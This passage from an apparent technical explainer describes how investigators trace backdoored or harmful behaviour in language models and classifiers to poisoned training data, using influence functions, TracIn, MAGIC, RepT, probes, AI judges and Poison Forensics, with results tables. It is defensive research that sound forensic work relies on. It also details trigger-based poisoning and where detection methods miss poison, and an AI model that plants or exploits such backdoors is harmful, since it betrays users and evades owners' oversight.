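where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is the score it gives to a harmful response when the trigger is present. Four training documents contain the trigger. Three are poisoned and have a target score of 1, and one is clean and has a target of 0. The loss on each document is ½(θ − target)², so training sets θ to the average target, 0.75. Each document's loss has gradient θ − target and second derivative 1, so the Hessian of the total loss is 4. The behaviour is measured by θ itself.

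| Document | Gradient | Influence on θ | Predicted θ without it | Actual θ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each poisoned document | −0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| Clean document | 0.75 | −0.1875 | 0.938 | 1 |

The predictions are in the right direction but slightly too small, because removing a document also lowers the Hessian from 4 to 3. The error is much larger when a group is removed. Summing the influences of the three poisoned documents gives a predicted score of about 0.56 with all three removed, but the true score would be 0.

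A second parameter shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose it controls the model's tone and has a curvature of 400 because 400 documents depend on it, and suppose the measure now depends equally on both parameters. A poisoned document has a gradient of −0.25 on the trigger parameter, and a harmless style guide has a gradient of −2.5 on the tone parameter. Multiplying gradients alone would give the style guide ten times the poisoned document's score. Dividing by each parameter's curvature reverses the order, giving 0.0625 for the poisoned document and 0.00625 for the style guide.

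For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it, often with EK-FAC. The attribution method TRAK reduces computation by compressing the gradients. The Hessian-based formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum with curvature in every direction, which is generally untrue of neural networks.

### Adding up gradient products during training

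TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* derives it from a single training step. If the step uses document z, the parameters move by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate. The loss on the logged response then falls by about

η × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(logged response).

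TracIn adds up these products over all the steps that used the document. A positive total means that training on the document made the logged response more likely.

Few developers save the parameters at every step, so a version of TracIn called TracInCP calculates the product for every document at only a few checkpoints. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that TracInCP gives identical documents identical scores. TracIn may score them differently because they fell into different batches. This would be a drawback if an attacker had planted many copies of one text.

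Using only the last checkpoint takes even less compute, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that this is common in practice. But the last checkpoint can understate a poisoned document's influence. In the one-parameter example, if θ starts at 0, the gradient product for a poisoned document falls from 1 at the start of training to 0.0625 at the end, because by then the model has mostly learned what the document teaches.

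### Documents the model has learned too well

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, show that standard methods for estimating the influence of training examples can miss poison. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. These classifiers always labelled a new zero "aeroplane", while classifiers trained without the zeros did little better than guess, so the 150 images clearly caused the behaviour. Yet none of the standard methods consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential images, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

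The classifiers had quickly become very confident about the zeros, whose losses were often several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs. A small loss usually produces a small gradient and therefore a low score. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. Planted examples are especially prone to it because they resemble one another, so each helps the model learn the rest.

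Their solution, GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), divides each gradient by its length before multiplying. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which depends only on their directions. GAS adds these cosines across checkpoints. In the one-parameter example, each poisoned document would score 1 at the final checkpoint and the clean one −1, instead of 0.0625 and −0.1875. A drawback is that a document that barely changed the model can score as highly as one that changed it a lot.

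Hammoudeh and Lowd compare rankings using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision as an investigator reads down the list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the fraction of the data that is poisoned. In this test, rescaling the gradients raised the AUPRC of existing methods by up to 25 times, and GAS scored highest.

Another version rescales each layer of the network separately. In another test, two layers with 0.04% of a network's parameters accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. This imbalance could hide a backdoor stored in other layers.

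### Differentiating through the whole training run

TracIn does not account for how later training changes a document's effect. Suppose the score equals θ, which starts at 0, and the model trains on two poisoned documents in turn, each moving θ halfway to 1. The score rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75, so crediting each document with the change at its own step gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.25. But leaving out either document would have produced a final score of 0.5, so each contributed 0.25. The first document is credited with twice that because the second step halved its effect.

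MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates this exactly. It works backwards from the finished model, tracking how much a small change to the parameters at each step would have changed the final behaviour. In the example, that factor is 0.5 after the first step, so the first document's influence is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses on test examples with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against about 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, on which EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%. They removed data at random, so the tests don't show how well MAGIC would find planted documents.

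The owner must be able to repeat the training run with the same random choices and data order. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes to the weight given to each document have small, predictable effects. Many ordinary training setups are not smooth. One workaround is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but documents that the model saw only before then get no score.

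| Method | What the owner must have besides the documents | Cost of tracing one behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The final model | One gradient per document, plus approximating the Hessian |
| TracInCP or GAS | Several checkpoints and the learning rates | One gradient per document at each checkpoint |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly | In practice, 3 to 5 times the cost of training |

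MAGIC requires a reasonable amount of computation for a single incident in a small fine-tuned model. For Ilyas and Engstrom's image classifier, tracing one prediction took about 15 minutes on one processor, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. However, tracing more predictions adds little computation for EK-FAC and TRAK, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward calculation for each one.

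Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by measuring a weighted combination of many behaviours in one backward calculation. An owner with fifty triggered prompts could therefore trace the average response to all of them with the computation needed for one. Chen and colleagues also estimate separate scores for each prompt from a limited number of such combinations. They tested the method on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

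### Choosing what to measure

To trace a backdoor with any of these methods, the investigator first turns the logged behaviour into a single number, usually the average per-token loss on the whole logged response. The investigator then calculates the gradient of that number, scores every document against the gradient, and reads the documents in ranked order, starting from the top.

Scoring documents by their effect on the whole response can work badly when most of the response is harmless. For example, an agent might spend several sentences explaining that it is going to list the large files, then write a command containing the attacker's address. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the harmless tokens in long outputs obscure the signal from the harmful ones. They instead compared the training data with a few known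 unsafe examples, which a classifier had selected and people had checked. The dataset had as few as 65 unsafe examples among more than 41,000 others. An investigator may have no known unsafe examples after an incident, and would then need a better way to measure the output itself.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the measure matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation followed by a multiple-choice answer. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger appeared in a particular context, and the explanation was correct but the final answer was wrong. Another 500 harmless examples, which a good search should not flag, had the trigger in a different context and the right answer. The attack succeeded 80.9% of the time.

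The comparison covers four measures of the model's wrong answers. Response loss covers the whole response, while explanation loss covers only the explanation. The answer logit is the model's raw score for the chosen answer, before scores are converted into probabilities, and the answer margin is that score's lead over the next-best choice. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for finding poison, averaged over three training runs. GradSim uses gradient products from the final model, and LESS is another gradient method.

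| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |

A random ranking scored 0.105, so three of the four methods did no better than chance with the usual measure. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, older gradient methods also did no better than chance. Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activity on two texts, averaged 0.492 but varied widely between runs. It also flagged the harmless trigger examples about twice as often as random selection, whereas TracIn with the answer logit almost never flagged them.

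Li and colleagues then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Because there were also 500 poisoned examples, precision and recall are equal in this test.

| How they chose the 500 examples | Share of the poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| GradSim, response loss | 11.6% | 81.3% |
| GradSim, answer logit | 22.3% | 79.5% |
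| Representation similarity | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| TracIn, response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| Removing exactly the poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn with the answer logit missed about 78 poisoned examples, too few to keep the backdoor working. The two results near 56% are averages of very different runs, so an owner could not rely on either method to weaken the backdoor.

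The method also needs both the input containing the trigger and the wrong answer it produced. When Li and colleagues kept the trigger in the prompt but measured the correct answer, the AUPRC of TracIn with the answer logit fell from 0.872 to 0.061. Measuring the wrong answer on a prompt without the trigger gave 0.308. An investigator who has a report of the harmful output but not the input that produced it would therefore have much weaker evidence.

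The best measure depends on what is wrong with the output. In a second test, some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations taken from different questions, on the same topic where possible. The answer logit and margin were much better at finding the wrong answers. Explanation loss was better at finding the mismatched explanations, where its AUPRC with GradSim was 0.596, against 0.242 for the answer margin. The score of the tokens in the attacker's address would be a sensible first choice for the agent in the folder incident.

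TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B but only 0.464 on Llama 3.1 8B, where the backdoor was weaker and representation similarity did better.

Some disagreement between methods would remain even if every calculation were exact, because the methods measure the effects of different changes to the model. On a simple image classifier, Li and colleagues ranked training examples by the effect of one extra training step on each, and again by the effect of full re-optimisation, which is what an influence function describes. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04.

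One in ten examples in the Qwen3-8B test was poisoned, a far higher share than most investigators would face. The best search removed about 78 of the 4,500 harmless examples, a false positive rate of 1.7%. If 20 poisoned files were mixed with 80,000 clean ones, a search with the same detection and false positive rates would flag about 17 poisoned files and 1,400 clean ones, so roughly 1% of the flagged files would be poisoned.

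### Changing the logged input and scoring again

One way to avoid wrongly flagging clean documents is to check whether a document's score depends on the details of the incident. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single image that a poisoned classifier gets wrong. It uses EK-FAC to calculate every training image's influence on that error, then repeats the calculation for altered versions of the image, each with a random new label and a change such as blurring or rotation. These alterations should break the connection between the poisoned training images and the error, so the method flags training images whose influence falls sharply in nearly all the versions.

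The experiments covered three attacks on two sets of 50,000 training images, with 125 to 500 images poisoned. One attack used a visible patch as the trigger, and another used a faint pattern across the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, has no trigger and makes the classifier mislabel one chosen image.

| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC precision / recall | Δ-Influence precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
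| CIFAR-10, patch | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% / 17.4% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% / 47.2% | 2.1% / 62.4% |

Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for the next-best methods. Most of the flagged images were not poisoned, which matters less for repairing the classifier than for accusing a supplier.

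The method sometimes stopped an attack despite low recall. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, it found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. Removing the other 80.6% of the poisoned images instead left the attack working every time.

Changing the label contributed most to finding the poison, while changing the image mainly reduced false alarms. Using more affected images also helped. On a third dataset, precision against the patch rose from 49.0% with one affected image to 66.7% with five, then barely changed with ten.

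Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable than starting from the incident. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, starting from the training image found 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked every time after retraining. The same approach succeeded on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is a reason to be cautious about using known training examples as the target, as Pan and colleagues do with language models.

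For a language model, an investigator could make a similar comparison by scoring the corpus against the logged response, then scoring it again after substituting a different file path and a harmless command. The Qwen3-8B results suggest that the rankings would change greatly, but the *Δ-Influence* experiments used only images.

### Scoring a million training examples

Storing full gradients for a large language model is impractical, so Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, keep gradients only from the last four blocks of the network and compress those from each layer to 64 numbers. They also leave out the Hessian, since they only need a ranking. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. At that speed, a billion documents of similar length would take about 44 days.

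Reddy and colleagues tested gradient-based scoring on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The test data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They collected harmful answers from two fine-tuned models and scored each code example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of those answers.

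A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. The gradients therefore linked the code to answers that did not resemble it. But even for Mistral, 13.5% of the secure examples outranked an insecure one on average. At the same rate, about 135 million of a billion harmless documents would outrank a harmful one on average.

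The method was more useful for cleaning data than for identifying particular poisoned documents. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a large instruction dataset, Tulu 3, whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. Training on the rest reduced an automated attack's success rate at eliciting harmful answers by up to 22%, a better result than filtering with a language model as judge. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, and an investigator should not take their removal as evidence that somebody planted them.

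### Flagging suspicious outputs as they appear

Attribution can also help detect an incident. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares each new output with a small set of trusted examples. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the losses on the output and the trusted examples rise and fall together. If they don't, the output may depend on a backdoor. In tests on fine-tuned language models, a triggered output scored as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98% of the time. The method was much weaker on image classifiers when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, and it takes more computing than checks that run the model once. It doesn't need the training data, so an owner who has lost the corpus can still use it, but it does not identify any documents.

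## Scoring documents by the model's internal activity or by reading them

Gradient methods such as TracIn score a document by how training on it moves the model's parameters. An investigator can also compare the model's internal activity during the logged incident with its activity on each training document, or have a second AI model read the documents and judge which could have taught the behaviour.

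### Comparing internal states with RepT

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, even if they share few words. A poisoned document should therefore produce activations like those from the incident, since in both the trigger is followed by the planted response.

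*Where Did It Go Wrong?* introduces a method based on this idea called RepT, short for representation gradient tracing. It has three steps.

1. Choose a layer. The investigator runs a small set of examples through the model and measures how similar each layer's activations are to those of the layer before. RepT uses the layer where this similarity is lowest, on the theory that its activations are the most specific to the task. If no single layer stands out, it uses the last one.
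2. Build a signature for the incident and for every training example. The signature joins two lists of numbers. One is the activation of the last prompt token, which summarises the input just before the response begins. The other is a gradient at the first response token, which shows how that token's activation would have to change to make the response more likely.
3. Rank the training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and the incident's.

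Suppose the activation and the gradient each have only two numbers, and the incident has activation (1, 0) and gradient (0, 1).

| Training example | Activation | Gradient | Cosine with the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and planted response | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Trigger and harmless response | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| No trigger, harmless response | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The gradient separates the poisoned example from the harmless one with the same trigger. But the published formula does not scale the activations and gradients to the same length. If the activations were ten times as long as the gradients, the harmless example with the trigger would score 0.99. In the experiments, using both worked better than using either alone, so both evidently contribute.

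For the backdoor test, the experimenters poisoned 250 of 5,000 instruction-following examples (5%). Each poisoned prompt began with "TY", and its response contained an insult. After fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters produced insults on more than 99% of triggered prompts. A second test used no trigger and mixed 250 examples of compliance with harmful requests into 4,750 ordinary examples.

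The table gives the percentage of each method's top 250 examples that belonged to the planted set, which is both its precision and its recall. A random ranking would score 5%. DataInf and LoGra approximate influence functions with less computation, and RapidIn is a compressed variant of TracIn.

| Method | Backdoor: Llama 2 7B | Backdoor: Qwen2.5 7B | Backdoor: Llama 3 8B | Harmful: Llama 2 7B | Harmful: Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful: Llama 3 8B |
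|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 23.1 |
| DataInf | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| TracIn | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 21.0 | 16.8 |
| TracIn, normalised by layer | 6.8 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 18.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| RapidIn | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| LESS | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 24.0 | 29.2 | 24.3 |
| LoGra | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
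| RepT | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 99.2 |

On the backdoor, RepT was almost perfect and the gradient methods were close to chance. The experimenters attribute this to the clean and poisoned examples being very alike. They also found that shorter responses have larger gradients, so a method that multiplies gradients tends to favour short examples whatever they contain.

Gradient methods did better at tracing factual errors. In a third test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a planted mistake, such as "Na" in place of "Ag" as the symbol for silver. On Qwen2.5 7B, 97.5% of the influence function's top ten were planted examples, but only 43.4% of its top 100 were, compared with 96.9% of RepT's top 100. RepT can also score the individual tokens of a suspicious example. In one case it highlighted the wrong symbol, so an investigator would know where in the document to look.

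These results do not show whether RepT finds the examples that caused the behaviour or only examples that share the trigger. In the backdoor test, only the poisoned examples had the prefix, so a text search for "TY" would probably have found them too. Li and colleagues' test did not include RepT, but it found that plain activation similarity tended to flag harmless examples containing the trigger. The owner of the agent in the folder incident could face the same problem, because genuine documents may mention the same company's file paths.

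RepT takes little compute on a fine-tuning dataset. It took 26 minutes to trace harmful examples in Llama 2 7B when fine-tuning had changed all the model's parameters, while LESS took 140 hours. RepT stored about 14 kilobytes per example, which would come to 14 terabytes for a billion documents. Most pretraining documents also have no prompt and response, which is a bigger obstacle. For example, the investigator would have to decide where to split the poisoned prose in Hu and colleagues' experiments before RepT could give it a signature.

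### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Planted examples make it easy to check whether a search worked, but they may be easier to find than the causes of a real problem. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri trace a behaviour that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

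The behaviour appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that teaches the model to favour accepted responses over rejected ones to the same prompt. Before DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with them if they included a format instruction. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request added "no more than 50 words". The format instruction works like a trigger, although nobody planted it.

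Xiao and Aranguri calculate two kinds of difference vector, both from the activations of the model as it was before DPO:

- The behaviour difference vector represents what changed in the model. For a prompt on which the two versions differ, it is the average activation over the new version's response minus the average over the old version's response.
- The datapoint difference vector represents what a training pair teaches. It is the average activation over the accepted response minus the average over the rejected one.

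Subtracting removes much of what the two responses have in common, such as their subject. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts into a single probe, a direction in activation space. They ranked all 378,000 training pairs by their vectors' cosine similarity to the probe. In the top five pairs, the accepted response complied with an explicit or mocking request and the rejected one refused, while in the bottom five it was the other way round.

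They also added the probe to the old model's activations while it answered. The model then complied more often with harmful requests that had a format instruction, but its behaviour hardly changed on requests without one. The probe therefore captures the trigger as well as the harm.

To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data, repeated DPO from the same starting point, and measured harmful responses on 120 real user prompts.

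| Change to the training pairs | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on a maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 | 63% | None noticeable |
| Swap accepted and rejected in the top 30,000 | 78% | Small drop |
| Remove every pair involving the four worst generating models | 84% | None detectable |

The last change was possible because 20 language models had written the responses. Xiao and Aranguri looked for the models whose accepted responses appeared most often among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. The 84% came from a variant of the probe that scores a pair by its closest match among the 150 vectors instead of by its match to their average.

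Removing four models is much less selective than removing 30,000 pairs. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would delete more than a third of the dataset. Each of the four ranking methods that Xiao and Aranguri tried also picked a different set of four models, so a high ranking from one method gives an owner weak grounds for blaming a supplier.

The two alternatives to the probe were an AI judge and a version of LESS adapted to DPO. Both reduced the behaviour less than the probe did when Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs, but both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried. An investigator who can examine only a short list might prefer one of the alternatives.

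Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, excluding the cost of building it, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. To find the 150 prompts for the probe, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 requests and collected 100 responses to each from each version of the model, both with and without the format instruction. An AI model had to score all 3.2 million responses, over four times as many as the judge read to rank the whole dataset. An investigator who already has a logged trigger could probably use far fewer.

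### Why a probe can approximate influence

A probe score takes no account of how training changes the parameters, so it is not obvious why it should find causes at all. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive it from an influence function. They start with the influence of a training example z on a direction v in the model's activations, instead of on one particular output:

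influence of z on v = ∇(v · a) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where a is the activation on the test input and the rest is as in the ordinary influence function. They then simplify it in stages, ignoring signs and constant factors:

1. Leave out the Hessian, as TracIn does.
2. Ignore how the parameters link the test input to the training example. This leaves v · (gradient of the example's loss with respect to its own activations).
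3. Replace that gradient with the activation on the training response minus the activation on the response the model would have given anyway.
4. For the cheapest version, drop the model's own response and keep only v · (activation on the training example).

Xiao and Aranguri's score has the same form as stage 3, but uses the rejected response instead of the model's own. The version that needs the least compute can give a high score to an example that teaches the model nothing new, because it doesn't account for what the model would already have said.

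Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the fastest version, 142 seconds with stage 3 and 1,170 seconds with the full formula, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues compared them on four fine-tuning datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, each half harmless and half harmful. When they removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained, the full formula's rankings produced the least malicious model on all four datasets.

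The versions that used less compute did well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with bad medical advice, but were much less reliable when it did not. On a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics, the version that used the least compute sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This is a concern for backdoors too, since a poisoned document may look nothing like the incident.

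A probe can also detect the wrong feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts without any examples of the concept each was meant to detect. These probes still classified 74% of cases correctly on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes, because they had learned features that usually accompany the concept. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe represents the behaviour itself. Adding the probe to the model's activations, as Xiao and Aranguri did, tests this more directly.

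### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that reads each document and gives it a score. Xiao and Aranguri used GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of every accepted and rejected response from 0 to 100, then ranked the pairs by the difference between the two scores. Because the behaviour depended on a format instruction, they also asked the judge to consider how closely each response followed instructions, but this did not significantly change the results.

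A judge needs no access to the suspect model's weights, and it can give written reasons for its scores that a supplier or a court could examine. After an incident, the investigator can also give it the logged input and response. With these, it might detect that a dull note about a software change links a file path to the attacker's command, though none of these experiments tested this.

At the OLMo 2 search's price per document, reading a billion documents of similar length would cost about $660,000, compared with $40,000 for the probe. Either might be affordable after a serious incident, but both would be much harder to afford for routine checks.

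The main weakness of a judge is that it has to infer from a document's text alone what a model would learn from it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) instead runs preference data through the model before training and records which of the model's own concepts separate the accepted responses from the rejected ones. These measurements predicted what the model would learn with an R² of 0.9, accounting for about 90% of the variation.

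As a check, the Goodfire team added goblins to some of the training responses. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers, including on unrelated subjects. The method found the responsible data, and the team could remove the effect. They had less success with two accidental behaviours: inventing web links and flattering people who had nonsensical ideas about physics. They could trace both to groups of training examples, but changing the data and training only partly reduced the behaviours.

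### Naming the exact document

Before accusing anyone, an investigator needs to find the responsible document, not just one on the same subject. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, built from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. The researchers trained nine open models on the articles, asked the models questions that the articles answer, and tested whether various methods could match each response to its source.

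The collection also contains paraphrases, which count as correct, and "anti-documents", which do not. An anti-document keeps an article's subject and most of its wording but lacks the facts needed to answer the questions. A method based only on text similarity will tend to rank anti-documents highly.

The table shows the share of questions for which a correct document was among the first ten, averaged over the nine models. The benchmark calls this recall, though it doesn't measure the share of correct documents found. The text-search column gives the best result from 11 methods for each model and type of question. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison of activations. ScoringModel is a small network trained on responses with known sources, and the wrong answers in its training data include anti-documents.

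| Type of question | Text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

Identifying a single document is even harder. With Qwen3-8B, ScoringModel ranked a correct document first for 59.5% of plain questions and 11.8% of indirect ones. A real corpus would contain far more documents that it could wrongly rank first. ScoringModel was also trained on responses to questions about some 2,800 articles, and an investigator with one incident has no comparable set of responses with known source documents.

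A backdoor may be harder to trace than a fact, because its output can contain little of the poisoned document's content. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier also warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the output. A document can contain the answer to a question even if the model learned that answer from a different document.

### What retraining can prove

A ranking shows which documents resemble the incident or could explain it. Retraining without those documents tests whether the behaviour depends on them. Xiao and Aranguri also retrained after removing pairs at random, which separates the effect of losing the suspected pairs from the effect of having less data.

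Swapping the labels provides further evidence because the model still trains on the same text. The 78% fall must therefore come from which response the model learns to prefer, not from the subjects of the prompts. However, the fall does not measure how much the original pairs contributed, because the swapped pairs actively teach the model to refuse.

Retraining tests the removed documents as a group. The 63% fall shows that some of the 30,000 pairs helped to cause the behaviour, but many others may have had no effect. Pairs still in the data probably caused the harmful responses that remained.

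A single retraining run can also be misleading. In Li and colleagues' backdoor test, removing the 500 examples that LESS ranked highest under response loss lowered the average attack success rate from 81% to 62%, even though those examples included only 11% of the poison, about as much as a random selection would. Results varied widely across the three runs, so an owner who retrained only once could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the search had worked.

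Retraining also requires the original data, a checkpoint from before the suspect stage and the exact training recipe. Ai2 (2026) publishes all three for its newer OLMo 3 models. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, told Ai2 that his team could therefore change one part of the training process and compare the result with the official model.

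## Removing groups of documents to see whether the backdoor disappears

Retraining without a set of suspected documents can confirm that the set matters, as it did for the OLMo 2 training pairs. An investigator can also search for the poisoned documents by removing one group after another and retraining to see which removal makes the backdoor disappear.

Removing documents one at a time would not work, because a single poisoned document may have almost no effect alone, as in Muhamed and colleagues' refusal backdoor. If an attacker has planted 300 documents and 250 are enough, removing any one of them leaves a working backdoor, so the test would miss every poisoned document. Shan and colleagues therefore designed their tool, Poison Forensics, to test groups.

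### How Poison Forensics works

The investigator starts by treating every training example as possibly poisoned, then rules out groups of examples until only the poisoned ones should remain. The method is for classifiers, so the incident consists of an input and the wrong label that the model gave it. Each round has three steps.

1. Split the suspects into two clusters. For each example, the investigator calculates the gradient of the loss between the model's output and a "null" label, which gives every class the same probability. This gradient shows how the model's final layer would have to change to know nothing about the example. Poisoned examples tend to need similar changes, so a standard clustering algorithm can separate them from many of the clean ones.
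2. Approximately unlearn a cluster. Instead of retraining from scratch without the cluster, the investigator trains the existing model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never seen those examples.
3. Rerun the incident. If the changed model is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original was, the investigator clears the cluster. Otherwise the cluster stays under suspicion.

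In the next round, the investigator splits only the remaining suspect documents. The search ends when the investigator cannot usefully split them further or rule out any more of them.

For the unlearning in step 2, the investigator adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x), null) over the examples in D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over the examples in D but not in D₁.

Here D is the full training set, D₁ is the cluster, F(x) is the model's output on example x, y is the example's label and ℓ is the loss. The sum over D₁ pushes the model towards equal probabilities on the cluster, while the other sum preserves what the model learned from the rest of D.

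In one test on an image classifier, the original model's average loss on the wrong label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. The loss fell to 0.02 (about 98%) after the model unlearned a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%) after it unlearned a poisoned one. Unlearning clean data strengthened the attack because poison then made up more of the remaining data.

Shan and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when a group passes the test in step 3, the share of poison in the remaining data is at least as high as before. The group can still contain poison. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, and a cluster of 500 contains 20 of them. Removing the cluster raises the share of poison from 10% to 16%, so the investigator could clear it and miss 20 poisoned examples. The method depends on the clustering to prevent this. In Shan and colleagues' experiments,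 the cleared clusters contained only clean data.

The test may also work differently on a language model. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly affects some backdoors. For those backdoors, removing a clean group would leave the loss about the same, and it could rise or fall slightly by chance. An investigator would need to see more than a small rise before treating a group as suspicious.

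### Tests on images and malware

The experiments covered six attacks, some on more than one dataset. The first three in the table below add a visible trigger and change the label. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew have no trigger and use slightly altered images with correct labels. The malware attack has a trigger but leaves the labels correct.

| Attack | Training data | Share poisoned | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
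|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (coloured square) | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNet (coloured square) | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan (optimised patch) | VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical (eyeglasses) | Photographs of faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
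| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Influence functions had precision and recall below 69% against the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

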